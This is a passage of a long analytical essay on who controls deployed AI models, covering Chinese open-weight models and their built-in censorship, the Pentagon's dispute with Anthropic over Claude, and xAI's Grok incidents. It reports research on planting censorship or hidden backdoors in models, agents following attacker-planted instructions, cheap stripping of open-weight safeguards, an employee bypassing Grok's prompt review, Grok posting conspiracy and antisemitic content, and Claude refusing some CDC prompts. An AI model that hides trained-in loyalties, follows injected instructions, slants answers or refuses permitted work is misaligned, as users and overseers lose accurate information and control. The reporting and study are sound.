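Export controls also limit how many copies of a model a rival can run. If one copy needs the equivalent of 16 H100s, Horinger could run about 5,000 copies at once and Colossus 2 about 70,000. This difference could matter a great deal if each copy were an agent writing software or looking for weaknesses in computer networks.

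The controls give American officials no say in what those agents do. A Chinese developer chooses its own training data and rewards, and American chips would run the resulting model just as Chinese chips would. The controls also do not make the developer more likely to be able to control its model. They could make this a little less likely if a developer short of chips cuts back on safety tests to catch up.

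Export controls give the United States a lead of perhaps six to nine months. American companies could use some of that time to make their systems safer before making them more capable. Kaplan wants developers to avoid letting AI systems improve themselves without human oversight, and a lead lets them wait with less risk of falling behind. But export controls don't require anyone to wait, and a company that fears its American competitors more than its Chinese ones may use the extra time to make its systems more capable instead.

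## Chinese models running on American computers

American export controls limit how many chips Chinese developers can buy, but a developer that publishes its model's weights doesn't need chips to reach American customers, because they download the model and supply the computers themselves. These customers can run the model, change it or switch it off without asking anyone, but a developer working under Chinese law has already shaped the model's behaviour.

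### Who uses the models

Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on computers in the United States. One of them powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The food delivery company DoorDash also uses Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. American law doesn't prohibit any of this, as Slashdot notes.

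Two committees of the House of Representatives spent seven months investigating, with these three companies as examples. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that in November 2026 their chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, warned that Chinese models could take years to remove once American companies depended on them. The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) compare this to Huawei, recalling that Congress heard in 2012 that the company's network equipment was a threat, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

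The chairmen expect models to be harder to find than radio equipment, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without saying where it came from. They also concede that the United States has no open-weight model that competes on both price and performance.

The comparison with Huawei fits only partly. A telephone network needs repairs and software updates, so its supplier has continuing access to it. A model's weights are a file of numbers that can't send data anywhere by themselves, although an agent that runs on them can use whatever tools its host provides. Airbnb's copy of Qwen would keep working even if Alibaba closed. The chairmen argue more convincingly that a company that adopts a model also adopts the "priorities, assumptions, and choices" of the people who trained it.

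### Filters on the service and habits in the weights

Chinese law requires AI companies to build the Communist Party's censorship into their models, according to Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line*. A developer can do this by filtering requests and answers on its own service or by training the model to avoid certain topics. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes filters in DeepSeek's official app that interrupt or overwrite answers on sensitive topics. These filters aren't included when someone downloads the weights, but the effects of training are present in every copy of the model.

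Running the weights on other computers shows which is which. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tried this in *R1dacted* with R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. They chose 96 sensitive topics with the help of an archive of articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, and collected questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and an AI model. They dropped questions that any of three American models flagged as unsafe, since R1 might refuse those for reasons unrelated to China. This precaution mattered because OpenAI's o3-mini-high had also refused about 83% of an existing collection of 1,156 China-related prompts.

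This left 10,030 English questions that R1 censored and the American models did not. The set can't show how often R1 censors, because the researchers kept only questions it had censored. They therefore generated 30 new questions on each of the 96 topics. R1 censored all 30 on 66 topics, and its lowest rate was two-thirds, on the Great Leap Forward.

R1 rarely refused outright. In 97% of the original cases, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer praising China or its government's position. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) calls refusals "hard" censorship and evasive answers "soft" censorship. Soft censorship is probably worse for readers who don't know the subject, because they may mistake an evasive answer for a real one.

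Naseh and colleagues then put the same 10,030 questions to other Chinese models.

| Model | Developer | Share of the questions censored |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | 100%, by selection |
| V3, on Microsoft's cloud | DeepSeek | 13.4% |
| Six smaller models distilled from R1 | DeepSeek | 0.15% to 0.30% |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | 0.13% (clear refusals only) |

Alibaba's QwQ-32B refused only 13 questions when the researchers ran it themselves, but it was much stricter on Alibaba's website. Alibaba and DeepSeek apparently complied with the same law in different ways, Alibaba mainly by restricting its website and DeepSeek by building refusals into R1 itself. An American company that hosts QwQ therefore avoids most of its refusals, but one that hosts R1 does not. Counting refusals can miss slanted answers, so QwQ may have been less neutral than the table suggests.

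The censorship also depended on the language and the task. R1 censored nearly all the questions when they were asked in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. When the researchers gave it articles on the same sensitive subjects to summarise or translate, they saw no censorship. A company that uses R1 to summarise documents might therefore never notice that the model censors answers.

### What the American government measured

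The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself, so the company's filters could not affect the results.

CAISI tested models on 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. It found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The rates were fairly low. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for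 DeepSeek's V3.1, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

These rates are much lower than R1's near-total censorship in the other study, but the two tests measured different things. Naseh and colleagues picked the most sensitive topics and counted every evasion. CAISI counted agreement with particular claims, so refusals to answer presumably did not raise its rates.

In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions. The model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI warns against comparing these scores with the earlier ones. On the new questions, a version of R1 scored about the same as Kimi in Chinese. An American company whose customers write in English would see the model agree with these talking points much less often than one that serves Chinese speakers.

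CAISI is not neutral. In its AI plan, the Trump administration told CAISI to look for foreign influence in Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". But the testing was more careful than Lutnick's statement suggests, and Naseh and colleagues independently found political censorship in R1's weights.

Some of CAISI's other findings soon went out of date. In 2025 a comparable American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best, but by May 2026 CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than its American counterpart on five of seven benchmarks. The 2025 evaluation also found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. But in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), no publicly available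 attack of this kind worked on that newer Chinese model. The weakness therefore belonged to particular models, not to Chinese training as such. Neither of the 2026 evaluations reported on political slant, so CAISI's figures for it come from models now about a year old.

### Retraining R1

In February 2025 Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer censored questions. The company identified about 300 censored topics, assembled 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and used these for further post-training. In Perplexity's own tests, the model reasoned as well as before.

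Naseh and colleagues put their 10,030 questions to R1 1776 through Perplexity's service and found no refusals or stock answers. They also got the original R1 to answer most of the same questions, so they could compare the two models' accuracy. For a sample of 600 questions, they used two OpenAI models to judge which answer was more accurate. One chose the original R1's answer 58% of the time and the other 62.5%.

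In one example, R1 1776 described the Chinese dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a pro-democracy manifesto. He was neither, though he had signed the charter. The original R1 got this right once it could be made to answer. DeepSeek's training had evidently suppressed information in R1 without erasing it, and Perplexity's retraining may have taught the model to answer freely even on subjects it had learned poorly.

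The judges were AI models and could have been wrong, and choosing the better of two answers doesn't measure how good either is. But with 600 questions, chance alone is unlikely to explain either preference. The researchers also found that R1 1776's answers were further from those of o3-mini-high, which they treated as relatively unbiased. This is weaker evidence because an American model has its own slant.

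Perplexity could do this because it had engineers, computers and enough people who knew which answers were wrong. R1 has 671 billion weights. A common method of training the whole model needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 10.7 terabytes, which would fill more than 130 Nvidia H100s. Other methods need less memory because they change only a small part of the model. Naseh and colleagues needed four older Nvidia chips to retrain a Qwen model about a hundredth of R1's size.

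Good training data can cost more than the chips. Experts who spent ten minutes checking each of 40,000 answers would need about 6,700 hours, or more than three years of full-time work for one person. A host can save money by having another AI model write the answers, but its own model then picks up the other model's errors and biases.

Tests in the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* consistently found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove "information guidance", the Chinese Communist Party's policy of steering public opinion through what people read. A refusal is easy to spot and train away, but guidance may consist of which facts an answer includes or omits, and an engineer in California may not know what is missing.

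### What a host cannot rule out

A model can learn to censor a topic with very little training. Naseh and colleagues retrained a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples and 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It scored slightly better on two benchmarks and slightly worse on a third than a version trained without the censored answers. A host that tested only the model's ability in science and mathematics would have had no reason to suspect censorship.

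In the experiment, the model also began to censor other Chinese topics, and it sometimes skipped its reasoning on unrelated science questions. An alert host might notice these side effects, but a more careful developer could probably reduce them.

Perplexity knew roughly what to look for because R1's censorship was notorious, but a behavior outside Perplexity's 300 topics could have survived the retraining. The list that Naseh and colleagues used has a similar limit. It relied on articles published in China before censors deleted them, so it would miss any subject that nobody had dared to write about.

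Training data might offer clues, but a company that hosts DeepSeek's models doesn't have it. In Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek describes the data behind V3's base model only as ordinary web pages and e-books. Even with full access, thirty bad examples would be hard to find in such a collection.

Just Security published a more optimistic view in August 2026, arguing that backdoors and ideological alignment are measurable and that the government should set standards for both. CAISI's tests suggest that ideology is measurable, at least on topics the testers thought of. Backdoors, such as a secret loyalty that appears only after a rare signal, are much harder to test for. A standard could still help a host catch known problems with little effort.

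A company hosting a model can also limit the damage without knowing what is in the weights. Airbnb's assistant mostly deals with bookings, where a political bias will rarely matter. It might matter if a guest asked whether a Chinese visa was valid for a stay in Taipei, so Airbnb could send questions like that to an employee or a different model.

### State media in everybody's training data

Switching to an American model doesn't entirely remove the Chinese government's influence, because American developers train on text from the web, and the Chinese state supplies some of that text. Waight, Yang and colleagues measured this influence in six studies in *State media control influences large language models* (2026). They collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and another 199,000 from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched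 for long passages with the same wording in the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, a public dataset for training language models.

They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which was only 1.64% of the total but about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer that blocked those sites would still collect most of the copied text.

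OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues gave the companies' models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media. The models correctly completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, which suggests that those phrases were in the training data. The tests date from 2023 and 2024, but Messing, one of the researchers, reports that newer models complete substantially more.

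To test whether such text changes a model's answers, they gave copies of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, extra pre-training on different Chinese documents. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than those of the original model in almost 80% of cases. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web pages had a smaller effect. After 64,000 documents, the copy trained on scripted articles denied that China was an autocracy, while the copy trained on ordinary web pages said it was one.

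Commercial models showed a similar pattern. When Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about Chinese politics in both Chinese and English, human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was about 50%, as expected by chance. Across 37 countries whose languages are spoken mainly within their borders, commercial models tended to give more favourable answers about a government in its country's own language if the country had less press freedom.

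That last result is a correlation, and people who write in Chinese may be more favourable to China for reasons other than state control. No one outside the companies knows how closely the Llama experiment resembles commercial training. Together, the six studies are still good evidence that a government can affect models it does not own or train.

This influence is much cruder than a developer's, because the Chinese government can't choose which answers will change. Waight and colleagues think the effect so far has been unintentional. A developer that notices the influence can also counteract it in post-training. The effect may be greatest in languages with little other text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) finds that state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur.

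### What the developer gives up

When Alibaba published Qwen's weights, it gave up the power to recall the model or cut Airbnb off. DeepSeek likewise could not stop Perplexity from undoing the censorship in DeepSeek's model. Alibaba doesn't necessarily get paid either. Bot Mutiny reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

The same freedom lets people remove safeguards against criminal use. CAISI points out that anyone who runs an open-weight model can get around its safeguards, however well they resist cleverly worded requests. The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees put the cost of doing so with Z.ai's newest model at a few thousand dollars in computing. An American developer had reported in September 2026 that this model could build complete cyberattacks on its own, about as well as an American model that had been judged too dangerous for general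 release five months earlier.

Around the start of October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks using a Chinese security-testing tool and a DeepSeek model, according to public reports that the committees cite. If the attacker was running a private copy of the model, DeepSeek could not have stopped the attack.

A developer still controls its next model. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and the committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The committees see free release as a way to make other countries dependent before prices rise. Replacing a model can take months because a company has to repeat its fine-tuning and tests, but competition among developers makes that dependence harder to exploit. Airbnb could keep its current copy of Qwen indefinitely.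 If Alibaba stopped releasing new versions for free, Airbnb would have to pay for them, switch to another developer's model or keep using an increasingly outdated one.

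## The Pentagon and Claude: running a model that another organisation trained

Airbnb can keep running its copy of Qwen even if Alibaba objects. The American defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was in a similar position with Anthropic's Claude, because Anthropic could not switch off the department's copies or see what it did with them. But the department also wanted new versions, which only Anthropic could train. In early 2026, the two disagreed about what the department could use Claude for. By the end of September, two federal courts had ruled in opposite ways on whether the department could treat Anthropic as a security risk.

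### Claude Gov

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Since March 2025 the defence department has used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security work. Anthropic supplied each model to the department or to one of its main contractors, and the models ran on the platforms of Anthropic's business partners. Contractors also built Claude into their own products for the government.

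The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance. In July 2025, it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon's records contain no mention of a supply-chain risk from Anthropic before March 2026.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to behave well, runs software that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and makes customers accept a usage policy. Claude Gov has a much weaker version of the detection software. It gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the software can't block anything.

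Anthropic also relaxed its usage policy for the department to allow offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It kept two prohibitions throughout, on mass surveillance of Americans and on "lethal autonomous warfare", which roughly means letting an AI system kill people without a human making the decision.

In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency, met a different kind of limit when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. A refusal stops a user immediately, whereas a usage policy works only if the user obeys it or the supplier discovers a violation.

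### Two prohibited uses and a deadline

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted the contract to let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating for the department. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be disastrous. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing laws, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

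AI models could make lawful surveillance much faster. Suppose an agency lawfully buys records of where a million people's phones have been. If an analyst needs ten minutes per person, reading them all would take more than 80 years of full-time work. A thousand copies of a model that each need one minute per person would finish in about 17 hours. The law would be the same in both cases, but part of people's protection had come from how long the work took an analyst.

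Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, saying that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, the two uses Anthropic prohibited. The department could still reasonably object to a ban, because officers might disagree with Anthropic about what counted as autonomous, for instance if a person had two seconds to approve each target the software chose.

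Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a December 2025 meeting to call them in real time if it needed an exception. A commander would hardly want to have to call a company during an attack. But Claude would have run whether or not anyone called, unlike a nuclear weapon that needs a code to work.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to put the term "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and keep it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency.

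Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government require companies to prioritise defence orders. He would declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Because the two prohibitions existed only in the contract, cancelling them would have affected the copies the department already had, but it would have done less for future versions. The department could perhaps have ordered Anthropic to train a new version, but it would have struggled to tell whether the engineers had done their best. An order also couldn't have made Claude reliable enough for autonomous warfare. Hegseth chose the designation instead, so the courts did not have to decide whether the 1950 law would have allowed his plan.

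### The designations

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that relied on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced on X that his department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

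That last order was the kind of pressure on contractors that Ben Thompson doubted American law would allow, and the department later conceded in court that no statute authorised it. Even so, before the district court suspended the measures on 26 March, defence contractors had begun reviewing their use of Claude, and many were looking for ways to drop it. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the risk of being associated with the company. Anthropic estimated that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures took full effect.

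Hegseth made the formal designations on 3 March under two laws. Section 3252 of the military code lets the secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets an agency exclude risky products, and only the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit can review such an exclusion. These were separate powers, as Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its appeal brief, so the company sued in California over the section 3252 designation and the announcements of 27 February, and in Washington over the designation under the 2018 Act.

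### What Anthropic could do to a deployed model

The department's case rested on a four-page memorandum that Michael signed on 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome. In her ruling of 27 August, Judge Rita Lin compared the memorandum with the evidence.

| Concern in Michael's memorandum | What Lin found |
|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation | Anthropic has no access to a deployed model and cannot shut it down |
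| Anthropic could change Claude's behaviour during an operation | It would have to train a new model to replace the old one |
| Claude could "drift" as Anthropic added new data | A deployed model is static and cannot change on its own |
| Claude could contain hidden biases or backdoors | The department tests each version before using it, and nothing in its records explained why that would not be enough |
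| Anthropic wanted to approve operational decisions | It had asked only for its usage policy |

Anthropic also can't see the department's prompts. When it offers a new version, cloud providers and the department test the model's security and behaviour. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with answers from people and earlier models. Anthropic answers questions and responds to feedback but doesn't run or supervise these tests. The department then decides whether to deploy the model.

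Most of this evidence came from Anthropic executives, who had an interest in the result. But the department had its own engineers and copies of Claude, so it was well placed to prove them wrong, and it didn't try. It had also ordered an audit of the Anthropic technology it already used, and never claimed that the audit found tampering.

The department changed its argument during the case. On 17 March, Michael told the court that Anthropic might well alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk in new versions. By the summer, the department's lawyers were saying that their "true concern" was not real-time access but that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model.

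Lin thought that concern was hypothetical, since the department could test a new version and refuse to deploy it. Her reasoning was legally sound because the department had offered no evidence that its tests would fail, but it is less reassuring from an engineering standpoint. Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the censorship that Naseh and colleagues trained into a small Qwen model, and a determined developer might be able to hide something similar from the department's testers.

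However, the same is true of every developer, and the department conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that Anthropic differed only in having lost the department's trust. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and punished it without first giving it a chance to respond. She also ruled that openly insisting on contract terms does not make a supplier the kind of saboteur that section 3252 describes.

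Lin doubted that the government believed its own warnings. Days before the designations, Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security. On 4 March, two days after calling the risk unacceptable in a memorandum, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, Anthropic and White House officials discussed working together on a new model called Mythos.

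Hegseth's two threats are easier to reconcile than Lin suggested, because a government can need a product and still be afraid to depend on the company that makes it. Michael's email is harder to explain, because someone who expects a supplier to poison its software would not normally try to sign a new contract with it that week.

### The appeals court and the next version

The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 Act on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the ruling, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning.

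Anthropic also told this court that it had no back door or remote kill switch. Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". He had made the same point at the hearing in May when, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), he said it hardly mattered whether the judges considered the current model or the very different one the department would need in three months.

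At that pace, the department would want two new generations of Claude within the 180 days it had allowed for removing the old one. Lin was right that it could reject a bad version, but each rejection would leave it using an older model while other armed forces adopted newer ones. A bank might tolerate that for a year or two, but a military that expects to fight opponents with newer AI has more reason to worry.

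Katsas then had to show that the wording of the 2018 Act covered the concern. The Act covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to "deny" its operation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical account from a technology trade association, reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On that reading, if Anthropic trained the next Claude to refuse to help with mass surveillance, it would be manipulating the model to deny the department a function, even if it announced the change in advance.

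Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He also accepted that excluding Claude completely was better than examining every contractor's use of it, which would have been slow, expensive and uncertain.

Henderson thought this reading was much too broad. The words around "manipulate" in the Act, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", describe hostile acts, so she read it as covering only subversion by deception. She thought Congress had not meant the law to cover a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government disliked. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements described a different threat. Krumins (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United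 States Department of War*, wrongly reports that Henderson thought Anthropic met the definition of a supply-chain risk, when she thought it did not.

The majority's definitions could describe almost any AI supplier, because every developer arranges how its model works and nearly every commercial model declines some requests. The department therefore has wide discretion over whom to exclude. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

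### Why both rulings can stand

Lin and Katsas largely agreed about what Anthropic could do to Claude. They were applying laws with different definitions of the risk.

| | Section 3252 | The 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An adversary | Any person |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Whether bad intent is necessary | Yes, according to Lin | No, according to Katsas and Rao; yes, according to Henderson |
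| Outcome | Lin set the designation aside | The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion |

Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252. A supplier that is not an adversary under that section can still be a person who controls a product under the other law. Together, the rulings keep Claude out of the defence department's supply chain but reject the wider campaign against Anthropic in the rest of the government and among contractors.

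The two courts disagreed about free speech. Katsas accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy but thought the department had acted because of the contract. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes him noting that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the department gave it more work. Hegseth acted only after negotiations had failed.

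That is good evidence that advocacy alone did not provoke the department. It doesn't show whether the department was reacting to the refusal or to the publicity, because Amodei refused in public the day before Hegseth's announcement. Michael's memorandum is better evidence on that question, and it supports Lin because it lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press among the reasons the risk had grown. The department also argued in California that Anthropic might tamper with a model whatever the contract said, which suggests that signing the contract would not have removed its concern.

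On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without any evidence of hostility. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. The full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three is a small number to predict from.

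### Who controlled what

The department decided which versions of Claude to deploy, which staff could use them and when to remove them. Anthropic could not take back the current version, though it could decline to supply the next one. Cloud companies could presumably have shut down machines they owned. But the department and Anthropic argued about a contract and future training, and neither side's case depended on who owned the data centres.

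The department also controlled use in practice. An analyst who asked Claude to compile profiles of thousands of Americans would have broken the contract, but Anthropic could have found out only from somebody else. Its only options then would have been to complain, sue or stop supplying new models.

Anthropic could hardly learn whether customers were following its policy without asking, and in one case asking made the department trust it less. On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Press reports in the court record say that Anthropic raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the operation. Anthropic said there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the designations that the company had no objection. Michael nonetheless cited the episode as a reason to fear that Anthropic might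 make its software stop working.

Anthropic had shaped the behaviour of each Claude Gov model before handing it over, and would do the same for the next one. The department could give a model instructions, test it and ask for changes, but it depended on Anthropic to make them. The majority called Anthropic's power over new versions a security risk. Any developer has the same power over a customer who wants its next model.

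### The government's case and the supplier's

Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain one, but none of them has a comparable say in who runs Anthropic. If each supplier could decide which lawful operations its products might support, American military policy would depend partly on the opinions of a few executives. A commander might also plan an operation around a supplier's software and discover too late that the supplier disapproved of the operation. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the department's position, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty.

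Anthropic's best argument is that it knows things about Claude that the department doesn't. Its warnings about Claude can therefore be technical advice rather than an attempt to set military policy, as when an engineer warns the army that a lorry's brakes are unsafe on mountain roads. The law can also permit a task that a machine does badly, so legality doesn't settle whether Claude should be used for it. The department could also have used another supplier. Hegseth himself said there were many others, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to one.

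Both positions can be right, because an elected government can decide what its armed forces do and a company can decide what it is willing to sell them. They conflict when the government needs something that only one company makes, or punishes a company for declining. Lin applied this distinction when she wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier but not to blacklist Anthropic for its criticism. The distinction also fits Dwarkesh Patel's preference for several centres of power rather than complete control by companies or the state.

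The distinction is harder to maintain when contractors have built Claude into other products, because the department can't remove every copy by ending its contract with Anthropic. Lin thought ordinary purchasing rules could deal with subcontractors, but Katsas accepted the department's view that checking each use would take too long. A narrower order to remove Claude from named military systems might have met much of the department's need without calling Anthropic a national security risk.

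### What a new supplier would change

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon around the time the department broke with Anthropic. A supplier that accepts "all lawful uses" solves the contractual problem, because officers no longer have to wonder whether a task breaks the supplier's policy. The department may also find it easier to trust a company that hasn't criticised it in public.

The department would still depend on the new supplier to train each new version. At the May hearing Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas worried that it was unpredictable and might not work as the government wanted. Switching to another company's model would solve neither problem. A supplier can sign a contract that permits all lawful uses and still deliver a model that refuses some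 of them, as the commercial Claude did at the Centers for Disease Control, or does them badly.

Buying from several suppliers would help more. If one withdrew or delivered a bad model, the department could switch to another, provided it had kept both working on its systems. It could also use one company's model to check another's answers, provided the two did not have the same faults.

The department could go further and demand the weights and the right to retrain them. Its own engineers could then remove an unwanted refusal, much as Perplexity removed DeepSeek's. But like Perplexity, they would have to find out what else they had changed, and repeat the work for each new version or fall behind.

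The department could train its own models, at great expense, to avoid suppliers' policies altogether, but it would still have to test what the models had learned. If Amodei was right that Claude could not yet be trusted to choose whom to kill, a government model of similar ability would probably have the same fault, and no outside supplier would be there to state this in a contract.

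## Grok: an owner of every layer trying to change its model's behaviour

An organisation that trained its own model and ran it on its own machines could change the model without having to persuade a supplier. Elon Musk's companies are about as close to that position as anyone. They own the Colossus data centres, the weights of the Grok models, the chatbot built on them, and X, the social network where Grok answers users in public. They buy chips from Nvidia, but have enough capacity to rent some to Anthropic and Google (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*, 2026). Musk has complained publicly about particular answers and promised to change them, so outsiders can compare what he wanted with what he got.

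### An employee's instruction

For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok kept bringing up the conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever users asked. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that one user had asked only for a baseball player's statistics. xAI, the Musk company that developed Grok, said that somebody had changed the system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning. Gizmodo quotes the company's statement that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on one political topic.

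Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that whoever did this had bypassed xAI's review of prompt changes. xAI reversed the change and promised more checks. The Decoder (2025) adds that Grok's system prompts then appeared on GitHub, where anyone could read them.

In a similar incident in February, Grok had briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company again blamed an employee for an unapproved change to the prompt.

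If xAI's accounts are right, the company chose neither instruction. It owned Grok, but an employee who could edit the prompt could change what Grok told users. The person responsible in May probably didn't get the intended result either, since Grok brought up South Africa even when users asked about baseball.

### Sixteen hours in July

In June 2025 a user complained that Grok was too progressive because it had said that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. By 6 July xAI had told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Two days later Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

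xAI apologised and blamed an update to the software around the model. The Post Millennial quotes its statement that the update, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, had "unexpectedly" brought back a set of discarded instructions. These made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. In other words, Grok had started to imitate the posts it was replying to.

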